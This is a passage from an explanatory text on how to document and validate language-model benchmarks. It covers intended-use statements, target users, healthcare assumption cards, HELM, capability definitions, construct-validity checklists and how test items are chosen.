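A benchmark can serve more than one purpose, but its builders should then say which one took priority when the purposes conflicted, and preferably report separate scores. They should also explain each purpose rather than just label it. The example cards by Bordes and colleagues list "Research" as the purpose of both MT-Bench and HumanEval (a set of 164 Python programming problems). A reader cannot tell from that word what a researcher may conclude from a high score.

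### Rewriting a vague statement

The builders of the grammar benchmark might start with a statement like this:

> This benchmark helps researchers and practitioners assess the grammatical abilities of language models.

It would be hard to object to this, but also hard to use it. It excludes nobody, and it would be equally true of a benchmark with completely different items. Here is a version for publishers:

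> Publishers of English non-fiction can use this benchmark to decide which proofreading tools to try on their own manuscripts. It is for tools that mark possible mistakes and leave an editor to accept or reject each one. A higher score means a tool finds more of the grammatical mistakes in edited British prose and raises fewer false alarms. The scores are not meant for deciding whether a tool can work without an editor, choosing software for marking students' essays, or drawing conclusions about how language models learn grammar.

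The new version specifies a decision (which tools to try out), a setting (a publishing house where editors check the tool's suggestions) and three uses to avoid. It also reveals two problems with the benchmark. The 500 sentences came from essays by language learners, who probably make different mistakes from professional writers. The yes-or-no format doesn't record whether the tool has marked the right word. The builders can replace both the sentences and the format, or keep the sentences and rewrite the statement for language schools. Either option takes much less work before release than after.

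The most useful exclusions are the ones that readers would otherwise be tempted to ignore. A grammar benchmark doesn't need to rule out conclusions about arithmetic, but a publisher could easily take a high score as a reason to dismiss the proofreader. It also helps to give the reason for an exclusion, so that readers know what else to check. For example, the HumanEval card rules out judging whether code is fit for production, because the benchmark has no tests for style, documentation or security.

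A quick test of a statement of intended use is whether it would lead anyone to decide against using the benchmark. If it wouldn't, it is probably too vague.

### Source users and target users

Benchmark builders often document where their data came from more carefully than who the scores are for. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes *source users*, the people whose content and judgments go into a benchmark, from *target users*, the people whose needs the results are supposed to serve. Source users include exam writers, paid annotators and people who post on the web. Target users might be students or clinicians.

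For example, developers might use a medical benchmark made from professional exam questions to evaluate systems for clinicians. Its documentation may give the origin of every question without explaining whether the scores apply equally to a teaching hospital and a rural clinic.

Differences between the two groups can be mundane. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units of measurement that vary between American and other usage. American forms made up most of the matches in all 11, from 62.4 per cent in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4 per cent in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Only 7.6 per cent of TruthfulQA's items contained any of these forms, so the effect on its scores may be small. But a British publisher would want to know whether a grammar benchmark treats "colour" as a mistake. In a separate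 experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei found that a strict scoring rule can reject a correct answer because of its spelling or date format.

### An audit of 16 resources

In the same paper, Nayeem and Rafiei checked how well the documentation covers both groups. They took the 11 text benchmarks and five large collections of captioned images. Two doctoral students, one an author of the paper and the other an outside volunteer, independently read the papers, dataset cards and code repositories. They scored each resource on six criteria, including source users and target users, using a simple rubric:

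- 0 if the information was absent
- 1 if the documentation explicitly mentioned it
- 2 if readers could inspect it through something concrete, such as a metadata field, an annotation protocol or a scoring rule

The two students agreed on 95 of their 96 scores. All 16 resources received a 2 for source users, meaning the builders had made the origin of their content open to inspection. All 16 also received a 1 for target users, meaning the builders had mentioned some audience or use but had not made it open to inspection.

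A medical benchmark might earn a 2 for target users if its builders labelled each question with the setting it represents, such as general practice or an emergency department, and specified which labels to use for which decision. A clinic could then calculate a score from the relevant questions only.

The contrast may partly reflect how the students applied the rubric. Ten of the 11 text benchmarks got a 2 for source users but a 0 on a separate criterion for metadata such as web addresses and language tags. A documented source or collection process seems to have been enough for the top score. Some scores for target users might have been higher if a clear description of the audience had counted in the same way.

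The rubric also does not measure how good a statement of use is. The rewritten statement for the grammar benchmark would probably score 1, because it is only prose, and "for researchers and practitioners" might score the same. The criterion combines intended users, audiences and deployment settings, so a resource could score 1 by mentioning any of them. The scores do not show whether a benchmark actually suits its target users, because the students assessed only what the builders had published. The audit is still good evidence that builders rarely turn an intended use into something a reader can check.

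### When the patient makes the decision

Even a clear statement of intended use can leave out a mismatch between the test and real life. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short card that would expose such mismatches. The paper calls it BenchmarkCards, but it is separate from the 30-field card of the same name by Sokol and colleagues, so "assumption card" is a clearer name for the healthcare card.

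The card covers two kinds of assumption. *Task assumptions* concern whether the exchanges in the benchmark resemble those in real use, which researchers can check by collecting a sample of real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* concern whether the benchmark's score tracks the result that people care about. To check these, researchers need to know what happened after the conversation. In one study that Raman and colleagues describe, health workers' opinions were a poor substitute for the outcome. The workers thought more highly of patient notes written with a model's help, but the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

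The benchmark's designers fill in half of the card once, with facts about the design. Anyone considering a deployment then fills in the other half for their own setting. The main example comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). For that study, doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has symptoms and must choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. After an opening question on the use case, the completed card reads roughly as follows.

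| Question | Assumption | In the benchmark | For patients using a model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Experienced physicians | Patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly: patients may omit or misreport symptoms |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | A conversation |
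| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No: the patient decides |
| What outcome counts? | Outcome | How often the model gives the right answer | What patients do with the answer |

### What the mismatch cost

Bean and colleagues first gave the complete scenarios to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent.

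The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to work through the scenarios as if they had the symptoms themselves. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

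The transcripts help explain why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Across all conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. This is understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct.

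Raman and colleagues used this study to estimate how much each assumption contributed to the fall in naming conditions. They relaxed one assumption at a time:

1. With the doctors' complete descriptions, the models scored 95 per cent.
2. With single messages written by patients, they scored 83 per cent, a loss of 12 percentage points.
3. With full conversations, they scored 64 per cent, a further loss of 19 points.
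4. When the participants gave the final answer, the score was 34 per cent, a loss of another 30 points.

By this estimate, a more realistic set of conversations could have revealed about half of the gap. The other half appeared only when people made the decision. Raman and colleagues caution that each assumption's contribution depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed, and that the figures may not apply elsewhere. They also calculated the last 30 points by subtraction, so that figure would include anything they failed to account for earlier. Still, the transcripts support the overall finding, since the models mentioned relevant conditions about twice as often as participants reported them.

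The size of the gap also depends heavily on which outcome is measured. For the course of action, the gap between the models alone and the participants was only about 12 points, and a patient's safety probably depends more on calling an ambulance in time than on naming the illness. The participants were not ill, and the three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a benchmark that scores only the model's output could not show whether patients follow better advice.

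Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores would have given little warning of how poorly people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent where the people using it scored below 20. Patients simulated by a language model did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted those of the real participants.

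The publisher's grammar benchmark has a similar weakness, because the tool marks possible mistakes and an editor decides what to change. An editor who has seen too many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings. The builders could add to their statement that the scores do not predict how many mistakes remain after editing, and a publisher could count those in a trial.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that assumption cards lead to better decisions. Someone also has to check the answers. A small sample of real messages may be enough to test a task assumption, but an outcome assumption can require a behavioural study or a randomised trial. Task assumptions are worth checking first, because there is no point in paying for a trial if the model fails with real messages.

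### HELM and the case for leaving the use open

With an assumption card, designers describe the benchmark and leave others to decide where it applies. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar view of its results. It tests 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a type of text and a language, and measures qualities such as fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Because some results may not matter for a given use, the paper advises practitioners to first identify the scenarios and metrics that fit their circumstances and give those priority. A company that wants to run a model on mobile phones, for example, should give more weight to efficiency.

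They also decline to combine everything into one ranking, because they believe no formula could reflect everyone's values and circumstances. They do accept that single numbers help people make decisions.

Liu and colleagues object that validity depends on whether people can use the scores as intended. If the builders let users decide what a benchmark is for, it becomes "difficult" to validate, and in particular to judge whether it measures relevant capabilities. They do not say validation is impossible. A hospital that selects HELM's summarisation results has chosen a use and could collect evidence for it. It would soon notice, for instance, that the articles in those scenarios are news stories, not medical records.

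But every user would have to do this work separately, usually knowing less about the design than the builders do. Liang and colleagues also admit that they assume their datasets are valid, since no common standard guarantees it. A user who selects a scenario because it is called "summarisation" makes the same assumption.

There is still a good case for general-purpose benchmarks, because developers release language models without knowing everything people will do with them, and nobody can build a new benchmark for every possible use. Shared tests also let people compare models. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96 per cent, using the same prompting method for every model. Because they started from a broad list of scenarios and metrics, they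 could also name what they had omitted, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English.

HELM answers Question 1 clearly, since it tests the language model itself and not a system tailored to one task. It could also answer Question 2 without giving up its general aim. A statement might say that developers can use the scores to shortlist models for English-language tasks, by comparing results from the same prompts with five worked examples. It would add that developers should test the shortlisted models in their own setting before deploying one. Such a statement would name a decision and rule out the most tempting misuse. Reviewers could then check, scenario by scenario, whether models that do well on HELM's version of a task tend to do well on other versions of it.

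## Defining the capability and tying it to the use

A statement of intended use names a decision, such as which proofreading tools a publisher should try. The next three questions on the ECBD worksheet are about what a system must be good at for that decision to turn out well. The benchmark's builders define each capability (Question 3), explain how it relates to the intended use (Question 4) and give evidence for the definition (Question 5).

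Naming a capability doesn't define it, because people understand familiar words differently. Bordes and colleagues warn that two benchmarks for "reasoning capability" may test it in incompatible ways. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, nobody can tell from the names whether one benchmark is faulty or the two measure different things.

### A definition in full

Suppose a team is building a benchmark for human-resources (HR) departments that want an assistant to answer employees' questions about the staff handbook. The departments will use the scores to decide which assistants to try out. The team's first answer to Question 3 is "document understanding", which could mean anything from finding a date to noticing sarcasm. A fuller answer might read like this:

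> The capability is answering questions from a supplied document. A system has it to the degree that it gives the answer the document supports and says when the document does not settle the question. The definition applies to employees' questions about English-language staff handbooks of up to 50 pages, supplied as text. The capability includes finding the relevant passage, combining passages from different pages, applying a rule to the facts in the question, and following the handbook where it differs from common practice. It excludes choosing the right document, reading scanned pages, knowing employment law, judging whether a policy is fair, and writing in a friendly tone. These behaviours count against a system: making a claim the handbook contradicts or does not support, even if the claim is true elsewhere; answering a question the handbook leaves open; saying the handbook has no answer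 when it has one; and repeating an old answer after the relevant rule changes.

Suppose the handbook lets full-time staff carry over up to five days of unused leave and does not mention part-time staff. If a full-time employee asks about carrying over six days, the right answer is no, but if a part-time employee asks about three, the assistant should answer that the handbook doesn't cover part-time staff. An assistant that promises the part-time employee a proportionate share may be describing what many employers do, but the employee could book a holiday because of that answer. The same reply might even get credit under a looser definition of the capability, such as "gives helpful answers about leave".

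The list includes the last behaviour because handbooks resemble one another, so a model could answer many questions correctly from its training without using the document. If the team changes the limit from five days to eight and the model still answers five, its original correct answer was poor evidence of the capability.

A benchmark can exclude things that matter to its users. HR departments may care a great deal about tone, but a single score that mixed tone with correctness would be hard to interpret. The exclusion of scanned pages follows Bordes and colleagues' distinction between a capability and the medium used to test it. A model that misreads a blurred "5" as an "8" has a problem with images but may still be good at applying the rule.

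### Telling it apart from similar capabilities

The optional follow-ups to Question 3 concern rival definitions and neighbouring capabilities. The most useful answers describe an observation that would distinguish two capabilities. To distinguish answering from a document from recalling facts, the team can ask the same questions again without the handbook. Questions the model still gets right don't show that it can answer from a document. Searching for the right document is also a separate skill, which the benchmark doesn't test because it supplies the handbook each time. An HR department whose assistant has to search through 200 policies would need to test that as well.

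Reading comprehension is harder to separate. School tests of it often cover an author's purpose or attitude, which hardly matter in a rule about leave. The team could say that its capability is one part of reading comprehension, and that a high score is not evidence of ability in the other parts. It should also point out that in some question-answering benchmarks, the text contains an answer to every question. Their builders have in effect chosen a definition in which a system never needs to report that the answer is missing.

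### From the capability to the decision

Question 4 is easier to answer when the builders start from what could go wrong in use. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) likewise recommends defining the outcomes that matter in deployment before choosing what to measure. In the handbook case, the outcome that matters is that employees act on their employer's actual policy. The team can argue that an assistant that often departs from the handbook will mislead employees, so departments should not spend time trying it out.

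That argument supports little more than a shortlist. An employee may misread a correct answer or fail to mention that they work part-time. The team should therefore claim only that an assistant without the capability would give bad advice, not that the capability is enough for good advice.

The other half of Question 4 is whether the systems could have the capability even in theory. A model that can take in only 20 pages at once cannot meet a definition that covers 50-page handbooks, unless the surrounding software finds the right pages for it. The team has to decide whether to exclude such models or test them together with that software. A definition can also require something no system can do. If a rule is ambiguous, no assistant can tell from the text alone which meaning the HR director intended. It can only report the ambiguity, and under the definition above it gets credit for doing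 so.

### Evidence for a definition

Evidence under Question 5 concerns the definition, so the team can collect much of it before writing any items. Liu and colleagues mention theoretical work on what a capability consists of and empirical work on where people will use the system and what they need from it. They cite, for example, surveys in which experts and end users said which criteria mattered to them in judging explanations of AI decisions.

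The handbook team could collect 300 questions that employees have sent to HR. If 90 of them are about personal records, such as how many days of leave someone has left, no handbook will answer those. The team would then have to widen the definition or tell departments that the benchmark covers only the other 70 per cent. The team could also give two HR officers the definition and 50 sample answers, and ask them to judge separately whether each answer counts for or against the system. Where they disagree, the definition probably needs clearer wording.

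People with no technical training can often find faults that a definition's writers have missed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. A colleague might notice that the definition leaves out common slurs. Disabled people might add that it leaves out descriptions of them as "inspirational", which an outsider could easily take for compliments.

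Language models can help draft definitions, but results so far are mixed. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Each definition lists the patterns the concept takes in text, with criteria for what to include and exclude. They tried a single prompt and a longer process with a literature review and a simulated panel of experts. They also converted a published definition of each concept into the same format by hand.

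A human expert then spent about 15 hours on each concept and scored the definitions from 1 to 5. For hate-based rhetoric, all three definitions got 1 for clarity. For digital empathy, the definition from the single prompt got 4, the published one 2 and the one from the longer process 1. These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because each concept had only one expert and both experts were co-authors of the paper. Newer models may well do better. But the low scores for the published definitions suggest that people find this work hard too. Agarwal and colleagues say a definition can fail by being so loose that its scope remains unsettled, or so rigid that it excludes cases that belong.

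### Testing a definition against scores

Once models have been scored, the builders can check whether the capability behaves as its definition predicts. Two benchmarks for the same capability should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different capabilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check with 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis.

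Common capability labels were poor guides to which benchmarks ranked models similarly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as within each group. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason poorly about what the text supports.

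Part of this happens simply because stronger models tend to do better at most things. In the same way, if a school ranked all its pupils from age 5 to 15 by reading and by arithmetic, the two lists would look very similar because older children do better at both. Desai and colleagues did not correct for models' overall strength. They also had to group the benchmarks themselves because the original papers described their targets so inconsistently. Two "bias" benchmarks may disagree because one is bad or because their builders meant different things by bias. Desai and colleagues urge builders to document the scope and boundaries of a concept, because without that nobody can tell which explanation is right.

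Refusal and over-refusal did prove to be clearly distinct concepts. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks could not detect. Models that scored well on one kind of benchmark tended to score badly on the other, as one would hope when builders define a capability by contrast with a related one.

This check need not take much work, because Desai and colleagues have released their data. The handbook team could run its benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings with those from knowledge benchmarks. If the rankings matched almost perfectly, the team would have reason to recheck whether models were answering from memory.

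### Three faults in SuperGLUE and HELM

When Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to existing benchmarks, they found problems with capabilities even where the builders had described their data and metrics well.

The SuperGLUE paper says that the benchmark measures general language understanding, and it describes one of the eight datasets as a test of causal reasoning. In tests of this kind, a model might read that a pavement is wet and choose whether rain or someone closing a window is the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues found that the paper neither defines causal reasoning nor explains how it contributes to language understanding. A link is plausible, since readers often have to work out causes that a text leaves unstated. But the wet pavement example could equally test knowledge about weather. If the paper had explained the link, a reviewer could have asked for evidence that the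 items depend more on language than on such knowledge.

HELM explains more clearly how its targets fit together. It starts from "practical utility" and breaks it down into seven qualities, including accuracy and calibration, though Liu and colleagues think those connections also need more scrutiny. The problem is that HELM defines accuracy by the metrics used to measure it, as an "umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric" in each scenario. Suppose the handbook benchmark did the same and scored answers by exact match, so that "5 days" was wrong if the answer key had "five days". The reply would be inaccurate by definition, and nobody could object that the metric had made a mistake. With a separate definition of accuracy, such as "gives the answer the handbook supports", readers could see that the metric was wrong.

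HELM's builders also treat fairness, bias and toxicity as measurable without "knowledge about the broader social context". Liu and colleagues object that the meanings of these words are disputed and usually depend on the setting. A word that is a slur from a stranger can be a friendly self-description within a group, and a measure based only on the text will count both uses as toxic. HELM's builders understandably wanted measures that would run unchanged across many scenarios, but they could have kept the measures and made a smaller claim, for instance that a score reflects how often certain words appear. Liu and colleagues do not regard such inconsistencies as fatal, but they expect the builders to justify them.

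### What 445 benchmark papers define

Three case studies cannot show how common these faults are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. (This review is separate from the study of medical assistants by Bean, Payne and colleagues.) The selection began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and NLP. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, which people then checked to arrive at the final 445.

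Twenty-nine experts divided the papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each, covering what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its metrics and its authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the result.

They found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, meaning that the term had other definitions in use or no clear definition, so only about 41 per cent of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness". The appendix tally, which also includes papers without a definition, lists 225 contested targets and 203 agreed ones.

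Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers generously accepted authors' own assessments as evidence, including the suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. On the ECBD worksheet, some of this would count as justification, not support.

All these percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on whether a paper defined its target only 53.7 per cent of the time. They would have agreed more often, about 66 per cent of the time, if each had said yes to a random 78 per cent of papers. Agreement was 48.8 per cent on whether a definition was contested and 53.7 per cent on whether the authors had assessed validity. The disagreement may be partly because "defined" is a vague term. One reader will accept a sentence of description, while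 another looks for boundaries. The review is good evidence that many definitions are unclear, since experts could not agree on whether they were there, but other reviewers could easily have arrived at different percentages.

Reviewers agreed far more often, 92.7 per cent of the time, on whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its definition. They judged that the claims did in 435 cases and did not in 18. This result offers limited reassurance, because claims can easily stay within the scope of a vague definition.

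### The construct-validity checklist

Bean, Kearns and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings:

| Heading | What builders should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise, usable definition, state its scope and what it leaves out, and measure any components separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills, test the effect of required answer formats, and validate any software that extracts answers |
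| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items so that they represent the whole task, check their quality, and include variations known to trip up language models |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what comes from earlier datasets, their strengths and weaknesses, what has changed, and how scores compare |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it, keep some items private, and check whether the source material is likely to be in training data |
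| Compare models statistically | Justify the sample size, report uncertainty, describe human raters, and allow for real variation in subjective labels |
| Analyse errors | Look for common failures and check whether they come from something other than the intended target |
| Justify construct validity | Explain the benchmark's relevance, connect tasks and metrics to the definition, compare it with similar benchmarks, and discuss trade-offs |

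They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item skipped. The checklist overlaps a good deal with the ECBD worksheet but is more specific about components. The reviewers classed 61.2 per cent of targets as composites of several abilities. The handbook capability is also a composite, so the team should report separate scores for finding a passage, applying a rule and recognising when the handbook doesn't answer the question. Otherwise, a model could score well overall while failing almost every question that the handbook doesn't answer.

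For contested terms, the researchers also suggest saying what the capability is not. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. A definition of this kind is often easier to write than a positive one, and it shows the builders what to rule out.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues demonstrated the checklist on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators say it is useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and that its difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues suggest marking how much of each skill every problem demands. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

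### How much definition does "reasoning" need?

Researchers disagree about what to do when a term such as "reasoning" has no accepted definition. Wallach and colleagues want builders to define the term before they design a test. Their process starts with the full range of meanings people attach to a concept and narrows it to an explicit definition, which specifies what to observe and how to combine the observations into a measurement. The builders then choose items, instructions and scoring rules.

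Mathematical reasoning shows why they think a definition should come before the test. Education researchers have several competing accounts of it, and benchmark builders start from different ideas. The MATH paper refers to problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper considers what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some benchmarks reward correct answers and others correct steps. If a builder creates the test without first defining the term, these choices appear only in data and code, where teachers, policymakers and other non-specialists can hardly challenge them. A written definition lets them argue about what the test should measure without reading code.

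"Settled" here means written down, not agreed by everyone. Wallach and colleagues expect builders to revise the definition when a test turns out to be too expensive or impractical. They concede that persuading the field to work this way will take a lot of effort, but they argue that writing down assumptions should be easy for researchers who say they already think about them.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the argument from benchmark scores to a claim as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, justify an inference I. The smallest useful inference is that a model would do about as well on new items from the same source. This is justified if the model has not been fitted to the test items and the items are a large random sample. Inferring success on other versions of the task requires evidence that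 results carry over. A claim about an underlying capability also needs a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others.

Builders who cannot meet these demands can make a smaller claim. On a recreated version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a better guide to which models classify images best than to how often they will be right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that if a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs agrees well with ophthalmologists, this supports relying on the system for that task, but not for medical diagnosis in general. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a benchmark that responds to a meaningful change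 in a model can be useful even if a broad capability label isn't justified.

The builders of a benchmark of logic puzzles would have to write rather different things depending on which course they took.

| | Explicit definition of reasoning | Narrow working definition | Bare task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 3 | Which meaning of reasoning they chose, which they rejected, and what behaviour reveals it | "Solving logic puzzles stated in plain English", with limits and exclusions | The puzzles, their source and the scoring rule, with no capability named |
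| Question 4 | Why this kind of reasoning matters for the use | Why solving such puzzles matters for the use | Why the score is useful in itself, for example to track progress between versions of a model |
| Question 5 | Theory, expert review, and comparisons with tests of reasoning and of other abilities | Evidence that the definition covers the puzzles users care about | Evidence that the score would hold for new puzzles from the same source |
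| Permitted conclusion | One model reasons better than another, in the stated sense | One model is better at solving such puzzles | One model would probably score higher on more of the same puzzles |

A bare task score is the easiest to defend but often the least useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka themselves see a role for capability tests, because users want to know how a model will do on many tasks that nobody has tested. An HR department, for example, wants to know how a model will handle its own handbooks. For most builders, a narrow working definition is probably the best choice, because it supports a usable conclusion and a small team can realistically gather the evidence. Builders who want to write about reasoning in general should take on the larger task that Wallach and colleagues describe, especially because reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are so hard to tell apart by their scores.

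The builders need to keep to their choice outside the worksheet too, including in the benchmark's name. If they report only a task score but call the benchmark "ReasoningBench", most readers will take it as a measure of reasoning, and the builders will have made the broad claim without the evidence for it.

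## Justifying the choice of datasets and test items

Once builders have defined a capability, they need items that systems with the capability tend to get right and systems without it tend to get wrong. Questions 6 to 8 of the ECBD worksheet cover the pool of available items, and Questions 12 to 14 cover the items chosen from it. Builders should answer the two sets separately, even if the benchmark uses the whole pool. A selection can miss rare kinds of items in the pool, and if the pool lacks a kind of item, no selection method can supply it.

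### Mapping items to the capability

Under Question 6, the builders describe the items, say where they came from and list which capabilities each one targets. A single item doesn't have to target them all. Suppose the team behind the staff-handbook benchmark has gone through 50 handbooks page by page and written 1,000 questions. It sorts them by the main thing a system has to do:

| Example question | What the system has to do | Items in the pool |
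|---|---|---|
| "How many days of unused leave can full-time staff carry over?" | Find the relevant passage | 610 |
| "I work full-time and have six days left. Can I carry them all over?" | Apply a rule to the facts in the question | 270 |
| "I'm on probation and my child is ill. Will I be paid if I stay at home?" | Combine passages from different pages | 85 |
| "How much notice do I have to give?" (this handbook requires an unusual ten weeks) | Follow the handbook where it differs from common practice | 35 |
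| "I work part-time. Can I carry over three days?" | Say that the handbook does not settle the question | 0 |

The team's definition of the capability includes saying when the handbook doesn't settle a question, but no items in the pool test this. An assistant that always invents an answer in such cases could still score 100 per cent. The gap arose because the team wrote each question while looking at a passage, and people who do this nearly always write questions that the passage answers.

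The team could fill the gap by deleting the passage that answers a question from a copy of the handbook, checking that no other page answers it, and asking the question again. This takes little effort and produces matched pairs of questions with and without an answer. The team should also add real questions from employees, who will ask about things that neither the handbook's writers nor the team thought of.

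Question 7 is about how each item provides evidence of the capability it targets. A good answer names a feature of the item and explains how it separates systems that have the capability from those that don't. For the part-time question, the team could write that a system that just looks for the words "carry over", or relies on what most employers do, will miss that the rule covers only full-time staff. Saying only that the questions cover realistic HR topics would be a weak answer, because that would be just as true of a benchmark for friendliness.

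### Working back from the benchmark's claim

Builders also have to decide what a system must produce for each item. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose a one-page record for benchmarks of office and professional work, with four fields: the kind of work the benchmark represents, the conditions under which the system does it, the product the work must leave for the next person, and the part of that product that is scored.

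In the third field, the builders list each requirement and where it comes from. The source can be the task materials (such as an instruction to upload a particular file), the builders' claims about the benchmark, or an inference about what the work would involve in a real workplace. If the score doesn't cover a requirement from the task materials or the claims, Hua and colleagues call this an *evaluation gap*, and the builders should add a check or narrow their claim. If the missing requirement is only inferred, they call it a *scope boundary*, and the builders can leave the benchmark as it is but should tell readers that the conclusions don't cover that requirement.

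To illustrate a requirement that follows from a claim, they use OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about a large collection of US Treasury Bulletins. Its builders claim to test grounded reasoning across documents, meaning reasoning from what the documents contain. One question is about national defence spending in 1940 and 1953. To answer it, a model has to find monthly figures in the right Bulletins, combine them and adjust for inflation using a price index that the question names but does not supply. The model submits a single number, and the benchmark checks only whether it is close enough to the correct one.

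A model that remembered the number from its training would get full marks without opening a Bulletin. If the claim is about grounded reasoning, the model must also use the right Bulletins, even though the question asks only for a number. Scoring only the number doesn't check this, which Hua and colleagues count as an evaluation gap. They suggest asking for the cited tables and extracted figures along with the answer, so that the builders can report grounded answers separately from correct ones.

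Hua and colleagues found a more serious gap in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, the model writes a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six of the benchmark's tests, but failed once the researchers added one check against the original file. They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and concluded that in 13 tasks, a model could alter content from the source data and still pass. They confirmed this for two tasks by running scripts and judged the others from the test code. Two researchers, working separately, agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks, so the exact count depends on a few judgment calls, but the problem is clearly common.

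The handbook team can use the same method. Its definition requires answers that the handbook supports, so the pool should include questions that the team asks again after changing a rule in the handbook. An HR department might also want a page reference with every answer, but neither the definition nor the questions mention page references. They are therefore outside the benchmark's scope, and the team can simply state that the score doesn't measure them.

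### Reused data needs a fresh argument

Many builders take items from existing datasets, which saves a lot of work. But the original builders chose those items for their own purpose, and their reasons may not apply to a new purpose. For example, HELM, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, uses the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ to measure accuracy and several other qualities, including social bias. Liu and colleagues found no justification for using BoolQ to measure bias, and no evidence that doing so works.

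Liang and colleagues define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" and measure it by counting words associated with different groups in the text that models write. They report bias for every core scenario in which models generate text. This explains why they include BoolQ, but not how its questions would reveal bias. A model that answers in the expected format will write "yes" or "no", and neither word refers to any group.

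Before reporting a score, the builders could check how many responses contain any of the words they are counting. Suppose only five responses out of 1,000 contain a gendered word, and four of the five are male. A model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Items that call for a short story about a nurse or a judge would give a model far more opportunity to show a bias.

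Liang and colleagues also give good arguments for reusing two datasets in HELM, each based on a feature of the data that makes the measurement possible. They use BoolQ to test robustness because it comes with altered items whose correct answers change, so they can check whether a model's answers change too. For detecting toxic comments, they chose CivilComments because it has labels for the groups that each comment mentions, which lets them compare a model's accuracy across groups.

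They also left out 14 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and quality, mostly because the measurement would make no sense, and otherwise because they doubted its validity. They could have omitted bias on BoolQ for the same reasons. They acknowledge that the validity of their bias measures "has largely not been verified".

### Asking experts to review the items

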